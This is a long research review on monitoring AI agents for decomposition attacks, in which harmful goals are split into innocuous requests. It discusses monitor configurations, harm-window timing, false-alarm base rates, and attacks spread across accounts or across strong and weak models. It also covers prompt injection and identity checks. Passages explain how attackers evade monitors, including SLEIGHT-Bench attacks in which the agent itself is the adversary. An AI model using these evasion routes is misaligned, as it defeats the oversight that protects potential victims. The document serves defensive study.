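The split tasks come from an earlier collection called DecomposedHarm, which has 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks. Each harmful task is a goal divided into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. The collection contains only the user's side, so Pramod and colleagues had an open model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, write the agent's messages, choose from 25 tools and make up the result of every tool call without running any real tool. The finished harmful traces average about 30 messages, and the harmless ones about 28.

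The benchmark contains 6,219 traces in total. Besides these 1,165, it has

- 582 harder versions of the harmful traces, with harmless requests inserted between the harmful ones
- 1,644 "refusal twins", which copy a harmful trace up to some point and then end with the agent refusing
- 2,828 prompt injection traces, in 947 of which the agent ignores the injected instruction

### What defines a monitor

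Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by what it sees, when it scores and how it scores. In symbols, a monitor is a triple (V, C, f). V is the part of the trace it reads, C is the set of messages at which it gives a score, and f is the rule that produces the score, here a number from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly malicious). The first alarm comes at message

t\* = min { t ∈ C : f(τₜ) ≥ θ },

where τₜ is the trace up to message t and θ is the alarm threshold. If no score reaches θ, there is no alarm.

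The study compared 17 configurations, of which 14 were prompts for general-purpose models and three used guard models. Four of the prompted ones illustrate the main differences:

- The *single-message monitor* reads only the agent's latest message and scores the action in it.
- The *conversation monitor* reads the full history after every message and scores the overall intention of the tasks.
- The *action monitor* reads the same history but scores only the agent's latest action.
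- The *quote monitor* uses two model calls. The first picks suspicious quotes from the history, and the second scores those quotes knowing only the user's first message.

### The harm window

To decide whether an alarm is in time, Pramod and colleagues mark three points in each harmful trace. E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. O is the first in which it commits to the attacker's final goal. O_exec is the first tool call from O onwards, which carries out that goal. The harm window runs from E to O_exec, and a first alarm counts as timely only if

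E ≤ t\* ≤ O_exec.

One of the harder traces has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71, with E = 25, O = 67 and O_exec = 68. An alarm at message 1 is early because the agent has only started looking up public information. An alarm at message 14 is also early because the draft the agent has written by then, though meant for harm, hurts nobody unless someone sends it. At message 25 the agent announces its first harmful step, so an alarm there is timely and can still stop every harmful step. Alarms at 67 and 68 are also timely because they can still stop the last step, but an alarm at 71 is late.

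A "timely" alarm therefore comes soon enough to prevent the final goal, but it may come after some harm is done. In this trace, the agent takes several harmful steps between messages 25 and 67, and an alarm at message 67 counts the same as one at message 25. The window here is 44 messages, compared with a median of ten for split tasks and two for prompt injection, where the agent usually obeys the injected instruction at once.

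### Results for split tasks

The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitoring model. Recall is the share of harmful sessions in which the monitor raises an alarm at any point. For recall and for timely alarms, the researchers chose the best-performing threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless sessions.

| Monitor | AUC | Recall | First alarm in the window | AUC on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
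| Single-message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| Action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
| Quote | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |

Reading the full history helps a monitor detect harm. For all nine models tested as both kinds of monitor, the conversation monitor's AUC on split tasks was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the single-message monitor's. Recall was only one to five percentage points lower on the harder traces, which had harmless requests mixed in.

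However, 0.904 is surprisingly high for a monitor that never sees two messages together. The score is probably this high because many of these tasks are not strictly decompositions. In 60% of the harmful traces with a labelled window, the agent commits to something harmful in itself before it reaches the final goal. The subtasks in DecompBench reveal less, so monitors would probably do worse on them.

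The timing figures are much lower than the recall figures, but even they are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same harmless sessions they used to measure false alarms. A company has to choose its threshold in advance. Pramod and colleagues imitated this by setting each threshold on 58 harmless sessions and testing on the rest.

| Monitor | Early | In the window | Late | No alarm | False-positive rate |
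|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversation | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| Action | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Quote | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

Late alarms are very rare. The quote monitor raises an alarm in time to stop the attacker's final goal in about 90% of harmful sessions, counting both early and timely alarms. But most monitors raise the alarm too early, before there is much to act on.

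The researchers read 21 of the early alarms to see what triggered them. Eighteen were triggered by preparation, such as a draft or a search for information about a target. Two came at steps that were already harmful, so the monitor was right to flag them and the harm had been labeled too late. Only one had no harmful content behind it.

It is debatable whether an alarm during preparation is a mistake. Stopping a real attack early protects the victim and harms no honest user. However, honest users who do similar preparation may set off the same alarm, and the false-positive rate is supposed to measure how often this happens. The harmless sessions in this benchmark are ordinary tasks rather than innocent versions of the harmful ones, so they may contain little such preparation. A security trainer who drafts a fake phishing email for a staff exercise could therefore face false alarms more often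 than the measured 10%.

The measure also doesn't count an alarm that comes even one message too early. The conversation monitor scores the user's messages as well as the agent's, and its first alarm often comes on the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its best share of timely alarms rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, almost as high as the action monitor's.

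A stronger monitoring model, Qwen3.6 27B, improved the timing a little, with 53.8% of first alarms falling in the window under the best configuration. Asking that model to think step by step before scoring made its output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered its AUC with all four prompts tested.

### Judging the action or the conversation

On split tasks, the conversation monitor and the action monitor have almost the same AUC. The agent does what the user asks, so the requests and the actions reflect the same goal. In a prompt injection, the instructions and the actions can differ, because every trace contains a malicious instruction, even the harmless traces in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that judges the conversation detects the instruction either way, and the conversation monitor gave 63% of the harmless traces the maximum score. Any threshold that still raises alarms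 would therefore have a false-positive rate of at least 63%.

The action monitor uses the instruction only as context for what the agent does next. To test whether this difference in wording mattered, Pramod and colleagues changed a published monitoring prompt to ask about the agent's latest action, and also let the monitor read the agent's messages. On injection, the AUC rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma 4 and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6.

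Guard models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Llama Guard 4 reached an AUC of 0.913 on split tasks and 0.803 on injection, and Qwen3Guard reached 0.897 and 0.634. Developers train these guards on categories of harmful content, none of which covers an agent following an instruction its user never gave.

### Sessions that end in a refusal

The refusal twins test whether a monitor responds to what the agent does or only to how bad the conversation sounds. In the clearest version, the twin matches a harmful trace until just before the first harmful step, where the agent refuses to continue. No harm occurs under the benchmark's definition, so any alarm is a false positive.

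With nine of the ten monitoring models, the conversation monitor flagged between 82% and 99% of these twins. It usually scored the refusal 8 or 9 out of 10. When an agent declines because the tasks look like fraud, it states that suspicion in its refusal, and a monitor that has to rate the intention behind the tasks treats the statement as confirmation.

The action monitor almost never flagged the refusal, but with most monitoring models it still flagged between 28% and 58% of the twins because of preparation earlier in the session. These false alarms have the same cause as its early alarms on harmful sessions.

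These alarms are wasted if they are meant to stop the agent, because it has already stopped. But a company reviewing the account may still want to know that the user tried to misuse the system. Pramod and colleagues accept that the requests give a monitor grounds for suspicion, and object mainly that the alarms take up reviewers' time.

### How many alarms would be real

Half of the benchmark's original split-task sessions are harmful, but almost none are on a real service. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are harmful. The action monitor, with a recall of 94.3%, would catch about 94 of them. It would also flag 10% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is 99,990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,060 would be real.

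In general,

share of alarms that are real = br / ( br + (1 − b)f ),

where b is the share of sessions that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. The next table keeps b at 0.01% and r at 94.3%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million sessions | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 1 in 1,060 |
| 2% | 19,998 | 1 in 213 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 107 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
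| 0.01% | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

If reviewers can handle nine false alarms for each real one, the monitor needs a false-positive rate of about 0.085%, which means wrongly flagging one harmless session in 1,180. For half the alarms to be real, the rate must be about 0.0094%, or one in 10,600. That is about a thousandth of the rate in the benchmark.

Pramod and colleagues also tried raising the threshold to keep the false-positive rate within 2%, using Gemma 4 for the single-message, conversation and action monitors and testing both kinds of attack. In five of the six cases, no threshold achieved this, because more than 2% of harmless sessions already had the highest score that any session received. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, flagged none of the harmless sessions with the threshold at its top score, and still caught 55% of the split tasks. But it was tested on only a quarter of the data,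 with roughly 130 harmless sessions, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as 2%.

The benchmark has only 525 harmless sessions for testing split tasks, which is too few to confirm that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low enough to be usable. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a true rate of about 0.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

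A company could instead pass flagged sessions to a slower second check, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with their classifiers. To cut false alarms from 99,990 to about 850, the second check would have to dismiss more than 99% of them while keeping nearly all the real alarms. That is plausible only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### Guard models on multi-step tool use

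*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise risks partway through a series of tool calls. The benchmark has over 1,000 traces in 12 categories of risk, including prompt injection, privacy leaks, made-up information and mismatched tool interfaces. Most of these risks don't involve misuse by the user, so the results measure how well models read traces, not how well they detect decomposition in particular.

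The 13 general-purpose models consistently did better than the seven specialised guards. Performance correlated strongly (0.79) with skill at handling structured data such as JSON, a format often used for tool calls. It hardly correlated with resistance to jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues conclude that a guard's main obstacle is reading the trace.

Pramod and colleagues disagree, because their guards did no better when each message had its own turn instead of being merged with its neighbours. The AUC changed by at most 0.019. This test is weak evidence against the TraceSafe result, since Pramod and colleagues' software had already converted the tool calls into simpler lines of text for the guards. Both explanations may be partly right, because a guard has to read a tool call and also know what would make it unsafe.

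*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) found that a guard's internal activity can show a risk that its verdict does not. The tests used pairs of TraceSafe traces that differed only in the description of the called tool. The verdicts of three guards picked out the unsafe trace no more often than chance, but a simple detector that read the guards' internal activity ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

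Jiao and Anderson's results do not yet show a detector that works on unfamiliar risks. They scored classifiers by macro-F1, which weighs performance on safe and unsafe traces equally. On TraceSafe, three open guards scored between 35% and 49%. Calling every trace safe would score about 33% on a balanced set. Detectors that read the internal activity of Qwen3-4B scored between 78% and 89% after training on TraceSafe examples. Without those examples, they scored between 42% and 48%, no better than the best guard.

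The effect of length is also unsettled. In TraceSafe, accuracy held up in longer traces and improved in later steps, which gave the models more behaviour to judge. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed an unsafe passage in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. As the texts grew longer, the share of unsafe texts detected fell by more than 50% on average across 15 guards. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the shrinking proportion of unsafe text, not to length as such. Both findings could hold if extra steps help when they add evidence and hurt when they only add filler. A long working day with a few suspicious steps would be closer to the second case. The traces of Pramod and colleagues are too short to test this, since even the harder ones average 42 messages.

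### Monitors built for timing

Other researchers have also found that monitors can detect harm without raising the alarm at the right time. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) studied 9,429 traces of coding agents, some of them well behaved, and labelled the step at which the others first broke their instructions. A filter with 847 fixed rules caught 86% of the violations, largely by flagging ordinary code. Only 23% of its alarms came within three steps after the violation began, compared with 24% for random timing, and over three-quarters came before any violation.

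One remedy is to train a monitor on when to intervene. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) labelled three points in unsafe traces: the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. Training rewarded their monitor for letting the agent continue before the first sign of risk, asking for clarification while an answer could still help, and stopping the agent once harm was close.

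The smaller of the monitor's two versions first intervened at the last step at which the harm could be prevented, or one action before it, in 59.1% of unsafe traces. It intervened earlier in 19.5% and missed 21.3%. Across five benchmarks, Gu and colleagues also compared how much harm each monitor missed with how many harmless sessions it left alone.

| Monitor | Harm missed | Harmless sessions left alone |
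|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 80.9% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |

ShieldAgent misses very few harmful sessions because it flags almost two-thirds of harmless ones. Even Claude Sonnet 5 flags 11.5% of harmless sessions, so none of these monitors comes near the low false-alarm rate that rare attacks require. The benchmarks cover many kinds of unsafe behaviour, and the study doesn't report results for split tasks separately.

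Gu and colleagues also paired 327 unsafe traces with safe traces of the same task, a comparison missing from the harmless controls of Pramod and colleagues. The smaller StepSafe monitor judged both traces correctly in 75.5% of pairs and flagged both in 16.5%. Before this training, its base model judged both correctly in 36.4% of pairs and flagged both in 55.0%. Training can evidently teach a monitor to distinguish a harmful session from a similar harmless one, though the trained monitor still misjudged at least one trace in about a quarter of the pairs.

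Another approach is to predict where a session is heading. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates the chance an agent will eventually break a rule. It caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. Giving an ordinary language-model judge three steps of context raised its detection rate from 52.6% to 57.9%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 38.2% to 47.1%. All these percentages would fit a test with just 38 harmful and 34 harmless traces, in which case the increase in false alarms would be only three sessions. The paper also counts a warning several steps ahead as a success, but under the harm window the same alarm could count as early.

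Monitors can do much better when the defender knows what to look for. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied attacks that plant fragments of malicious content among cooperating agents for a later step to assemble. A detector trained on this type of attack alone flagged 99.5% of cases with a 1% false-positive rate, nearly always in time to stop the run. But a detector for one known pattern is of limited help against someone who splits a task by hand, because they can choose any goal and divide it in any way.

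### How far to trust the results

Gemma 4 was shown the attacker's goal when it generated the agent messages and tool results in the main benchmark, all of which it wrote. The text might therefore contain clues to the goal that a monitor could detect but that a real session wouldn't contain. To check, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 harmful traces without showing Gemma the goal. With the new traces, the conversation monitor's AUC after eight messages was 0.881, compared with 0.885 with the originals. This leak therefore seems to matter little, though they couldn't rule out others.

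The timing results depend on Claude Opus 5's labels for where the first harmful commitment occurred in each split task. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same traces and chose the same message in 27. The two models mostly disagreed about whether an action was harmful at all, and that judgment also determines whether an alarm counts as early or timely. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful traces. The researchers left these out of the timing results but still counted them as harmful for the AUC.

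The biggest gap is that the main tests don't include an attacker who adapts to the monitor. In a small additional experiment, a model reworded the agent's explanations in 40 split-task traces that the action monitor had caught. It got only one of them past the monitor at the 10% setting. But the tool calls were fixed, so the model could change only how the agent described its actions. A real attacker could also try different actions to reach the same goal.

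Tests suggest that monitors miss many more attacks when the attacker has more freedom. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks written to evade monitors. A Claude Opus 4.6 monitor with a 1% false-positive rate missed 20 of them in all ten attempts. In those attacks the agent itself is the adversary and plans its own actions, so it has more control than a user who has to work through a cooperative agent. A user who adapts probably succeeds between one time in 40 and one time in two, and a benchmark of fixed traces can't narrow that range.

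## What if the parts are spread over sessions, accounts or models?

A monitor that reads a whole session can catch a split task only if all the parts are in that session. Otherwise, the provider first has to work out which requests belong together. This is feasible when they come from one account and much harder when they come from several. It is usually impossible when the attacker does part of the work on another company's model or on their own computer.

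### Combining models that are safe on their own

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse two models together even if each is safe by itself. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A strong model with good safety training can do the difficult part, and a weak model that rarely refuses can do the rest. The strong model never receives a harmful request, so the attack works even if its safety training is perfect.

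This only loosely fits the definition of a decomposition attack, because one part is harmful on its own. But that part goes to the weak model, so the strong model's filters still check only harmless requests.

The researchers paired three Claude 3 models with five weaker open models for text, and DALL·E 3 with an old version of Stable Diffusion for images. The table shows the success rates for some of these pairs. The figures for one model alone are the better of two attempts, one with the whole task in a single request and one with the task split and the model doing every part.

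| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a hidden flaw (Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus) | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a hidden flaw (Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images, everyday scenes | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Explicit images, unrealistic scenes | 2% | 0% | 30% |
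| Explicit images, unusual poses | 12% | 1% | 54% |

On the first task, Claude 3 Opus alone had a success rate of 0% and Llama 2 70B alone about 3%, but together they reached 43%. A company that tested either model alone could reasonably have called it safe. Testing Opus with one other model might also have missed the risk, since the rate with the smaller Llama 2 13B was only 4%. An unchanged model can therefore become riskier after its release, because someone else releases a model that works better in combination with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep reassessing a model for as long as it is in use.

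The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. GPT-4 judged whether the code would work and whether it contained the intended flaw. The researchers labelled the images themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. Brown and colleagues point out that newer strong models don't refuse the paper's example hacking tasks. Someone with access to one of those models wouldn't need a second model for these tasks.

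### Measuring what the strong model adds

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown and colleagues study an attacker who has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with them. The weak model splits the task into separate questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. The researchers set out to test only tasks for which the attacker would need both models. The defender can follow each user's requests under a stable account, and tries to stop misuse without disturbing honest users.

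Misuse uplift is the extra success that the attacker gains from the strong model:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Uplift is r_attack minus r_weak, where r_attack is the share of a set of harmful tasks, T, that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model completes 30 of 100 tasks alone and the attacker completes 55 with help, the uplift is 25 percentage points.

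This definition puts demands on the test questions:

- The weak model has to get them wrong, as in DecompBench, or the strong model can't add much.
- Safety-trained strong models have to refuse them. If they answer, the attacker can simply ask, and the test can't show whether splitting avoids a refusal.
- Strong models without that training have to be able to answer them. Otherwise, a failed attack might only mean that the question was too hard.

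Older tests often don't meet the second requirement. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge. Brown and colleagues had a model write harder and more harmful questions. About 1% met all the requirements, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and 15 in cybersecurity.

The next table shows the share of the biology questions that the attacker answered correctly. It includes results for the best of four jailbreak methods and the better of two versions of the decomposition attack.

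| Strong model | Asked directly | Jailbreak | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

Splitting the task clearly beat the best jailbreak only against o3 and GPT-5. The gap was largest for GPT-5, which was the hardest of the seven models to jailbreak. This fits the idea that better training against jailbreaks does less to stop split tasks than to stop jailbreaks.

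But the rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a model that refuses everything scores zero, while guessing among four options scores about 25%. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored close to 25%. By the paper's definition, splitting gave an uplift of roughly 25 points with GPT-5, and the jailbreaks left the attacker worse off than guessing.

GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the separate questions, so many of them probably still looked suspicious. In DecompBench, it refused at least one part in only 9.1% of the split tasks. With just 50 questions, the choice of questions alone gives the 50.6% a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The answer key consists of answers that three strong models agreed on, so some may be wrong.

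The uplift also depends heavily on the weak model. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger open model, answered 68% of the questions alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% either way. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71%, but it started low partly because it refused some questions, and an attacker could train those refusals away. As open models improve, attackers no longer need the strong model for questions of this difficulty, so guarding it protects less.

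Brown and colleagues reply that a guarded model can still help an attacker who already has an equally capable model. The provider may run the guarded model 100 times as fast as the attacker could run their own, or connect it to tools and private data. Such an advantage is plausible for long agent tasks, but their multiple-choice questions don't measure it.

### Judging the user instead of the request

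The researchers first tested whether a guard model, Llama Guard 3, could recognise the separate requests. It reached an AUC of 0.60 on split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The harmless requests in this test were parts of WMDP questions, which strong models readily answer. They were therefore closer in subject to the attacks than most real traffic, but a biology student might well send similar ones.

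Brown and colleagues then built a stateful defence that judges each user's most suspicious requests together:

1. The trained guard scores every request for how harmful it looks.
2. The system stores up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring requests, from all of that user's sessions.
3. When a new request arrives, a judge model reads the stored requests, ordered from most to least suspicious.
4. The judge decides whether they suggest misuse when taken together.
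5. If so, the system flags the user and denies further requests.

Storing a user's most suspicious requests, rather than the latest ones, keeps an early warning sign on record through months of ordinary use, although harmless traffic still weakens the defence. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single requests to 0.86 when judging users. The smaller Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge has to be good at recognising how requests fit together.

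An AUC of 0.86 also leaves many false alarms. At a setting that caught 90% of the harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of the alarms were real. The paper calls the other 81% to 87% a false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false. Each simulated user was a random mixture of 10 to 400 requests. A real person's requests are more closely related, which could help the judge or mislead it.

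### What the defence needs

Linking a user's sessions matters because new sessions help the attacker. *Magnet* compared setups across nine models and two harmful goals, in 1,080 runs. A run counted as a success if it achieved at least half of the goal's components. The average success rate was 18.7% with a single request, 26% with several turns and 37.4% with a new agent for each part.

A provider has to keep records to link sessions. Storing 30 requests per user keeps much less than a full history, but those requests are the ones that look most suspicious. If a novelist once asked how a character might poison someone, the provider would have that question on file.

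*Magnet* describes a way to store less text. After each session, the system fills in a checklist of harmful components and records which ones the user has obtained. It combines the checklists with

inventory = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ,

where each v is one session's list of ones and zeros. A component stays in the inventory once any session has produced it, and harmless or repeated sessions change nothing. The system raises an alarm when the inventory covers a large enough share of a known attack. This requires experts to list the attacks and their components in advance, so a new kind of attack could go unnoticed. The checklist is also still a record of suspicion about a named account.

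Both defences assume an attacker stays with one account. Brown and colleagues argue that opening more accounts takes effort and money, and that switching between them may look unusual. These obstacles hinder a campaign of thousands of requests more than an attack with six subtasks, the average in DecompBench.

### When the provider can't link the accounts

Suppose seven accounts each ask the puzzle assistant for a different letter of LANTERN. They may belong to seven readers who each want a hint, or to one reader who wants the whole word. If the newspaper's records are the same in both cases, the newspaper cannot determine from them which is true. Sun and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even for a defender that knows exactly what each request provides and has unlimited computing power.

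They also work out what protection costs in this situation. If the attacker makes one attempt at each part, the lowest success rate that any defence can guarantee is

max( 0, 1 − B/D ).

For a single task, D is the number of honest requests for the necessary part that the fewest honest users want, and B is the average number of honest requests the defender is willing to block. Say 20 honest readers ask for the third letter, and every other letter is more popular. The newspaper can't tell the attacker's request from the other 20, so it has to block all of them to stop the attack for certain. If it will block only five honest requests on average, the attacker succeeds at least 75% of the time.

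Across Sun and colleagues' 91 tasks, D adds up to 1,998 of the 11,393 honest requests, or 17.5%. Even with an ideal defence, a company that blocked at most 1% of honest requests would therefore have to let about 94% of attacks through.

The result is much better if honest users have established accounts and attackers use new ones. In the most favourable arrangement, a rule that blocks unfamiliar accounts stopped every attack while denying about 0.8% of the honest requests. But the advantage shrinks if attackers can try again. With the limit at 1%, their success rate rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Blocking unfamiliar accounts also puts the burden on honest newcomers.

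Defences that a company could run did worse than the theoretical ideal. Sun and colleagues allowed each defence to block at most 1% of the honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On the main test set, the best defence within those limits let 97.6% of attacks through. Another policy had an exact list of what every request provided, but no information about who would combine the answers. It stopped every attack when it pooled all users' requests, but it also blocked 22.3% of the honest requests for the same parts. With separate records for each account, it blocked nobody and every attack succeeded.

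These figures depend on how many honest users want the same parts. The researchers generated those honest requests themselves, and nobody has measured the ratio of honest to attack requests on a real service. On a separate set of tasks, with only one honest request for each attack request, attackers facing one defence had a success rate of 39.8% on their first attempt and 84.2% with up to five attempts.

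*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has collected enough warning signs, a language model reads the related sessions together and decides whether to block it. Most requests never reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

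In tests on cybersecurity attacks hidden in ordinary coding and web sessions, with ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks at false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. A standard monitor that judged each session alone caught 75% at 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard one caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. At that rate, either monitor would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations.

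The two studies differ mainly in their harmless traffic. Ordinary coding work rarely resembles a step in a break-in, so a group of related suspicious requests stands out. Sun and colleagues deliberately included honest users who wanted the same things as the attacker. They also adapted the grouping method to their own test, where it blocked nothing at a setting within their limits. Grouping by content is therefore promising when few honest people ask for the parts, but helps little when many do.

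Other researchers have tried defences that don't rely on accounts. Liao and colleagues propose searching all sessions for requests that share the new request's likely purpose, even if the wording differs. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a defence for traffic with no user identities and reports that it did substantially better than earlier methods. Sun and Xiao worked on both *TwinGate* and the later study of unlinkable accounts, which found much weaker results. In that study, settings that kept *TwinGate* within the 1% limit for honest requests for the same parts blocked between 43% and 63% of ordinary traffic.

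Companies face a related problem when groups of accounts jointly collect a model's answers to copy it. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes a monitor that summarises each account's topics every week and looks for a group whose topics shift in the same direction. It compares that group with groups of ordinary users from past weeks, because honest users' topics can also shift together, as when a class gets the same assignment. The monitor is better suited to copying, where many accounts send large numbers of requests, than to a split task with one request per account.

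### Identity checks

If the content of requests can't show who is behind them, a provider can ask users to prove who they are. Sun and colleagues conclude that effective protection must either link accounts reliably or impose a real cost on new identities and repeated attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks, and cite the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

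Anthropic and OpenAI already verify some users' identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to show a physical government photo ID, and sometimes take a live selfie, when they use certain capabilities or during routine checks. Anthropic says its contractor Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic can access them when needed, such as to review an appeal, but doesn't train models on them. According to its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI also occasionally asks for a government ID.

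OpenAI also uses identity checks in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted security workers more permissive models than ordinary accounts get. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them, and reports plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

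Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 1, 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. This makes it harder for someone else to take over a verified account.

Programmes like this can spare honest specialists many refusals, but they do little against decomposition attacks, because they restrict the most sensitive capabilities and a split task uses requests that any account may send. To link those requests, a provider would have to verify ordinary users too.

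That would reduce privacy much more. Many people ask chatbots about their health, debts or politics, and some would stop if their passport were linked to the conversation. A central store of identity documents is also a target for thieves. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, photocopies or student cards, which excludes anyone without a suitable physical document. A determined attacker may still borrow or buy someone else's identity.

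Identity checks could still be worthwhile if they make extra accounts hard enough to get. Even imperfect checks could help, since an attacker who needs six accounts would have to get through six times. A privacy-preserving credential, which Sun and colleagues list among the possible defences, could in principle show, without revealing a user's name, that they have only one account. But neither a credential nor a passport shows what someone intends to do, and the soldier who planned the Cybertruck explosion could probably have passed an identity check.

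### Sharing between providers

Even if one company could link all of a user's accounts, the user could send half of a task to Claude and half to ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to share information to detect that.

The main channel for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee in June that it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, they agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks, data poisoning and technical signs of a cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats this exchange as separate from incident reporting, in which companies inform the authorities after something has gone wrong.

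Companies can also share information about particular groups of attackers. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that in April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced plans to use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models.

Warnings of this kind can help one company recognise a method or group that another has already identified. They wouldn't reveal a new split task, because neither company would have found anything wrong with its half. To detect one, the companies would have to use a common identifier to compare ordinary requests from users they don't suspect.

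The argument for linking users' activity across companies is that attackers can already work across several models, while defenders can't. But this would create a record of each person's questions across several services, and most of those questions would be private and almost all would be innocent. A mistake by one company could then lock someone out of every service. Linking would also conflict with Anthropic's current promise to share identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners, except where the law requires more. Companies could instead share only the accounts they have already banned after review, but this would miss anyone whom no company has caught.

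Neither scheme covers the attack that Jones and colleagues described if the weak model runs on the attacker's own computer. The strong model's provider has a record of some harmless requests, but no company has a record of the rest of the attack.

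## Which other defences exist, and what do they cost legitimate users?

An agent can learn in advance how its tools could do harm, and a system's owner can limit what the agent can do there. Neither defence depends on recognising a harmful purpose in a stream of requests. ToolShield, the best-tested example of advance learning, lowered attack success rates by about 30 percentage points, and agents that used it refused none of the ordinary tasks in the test. Limits on what an agent can do have much less published evidence, and many stop working if the attacker controls the computer the agent runs on. Companies can also make their filters stricter, but filters already hinder security professionals.

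### Teaching an agent how its tools can do harm

Li and colleagues, who built MT-AgentRisk, developed ToolShield because safety training concentrates on harmful text, while developers keep giving agents new tools after training ends. When a developer adds a tool, the agent prepares in four steps:

1. It reads the tool's documentation, works out which functions could do harm and writes test tasks for them, some in one message and some spread over several. It skips functions that only read data.
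2. It attempts the tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage.
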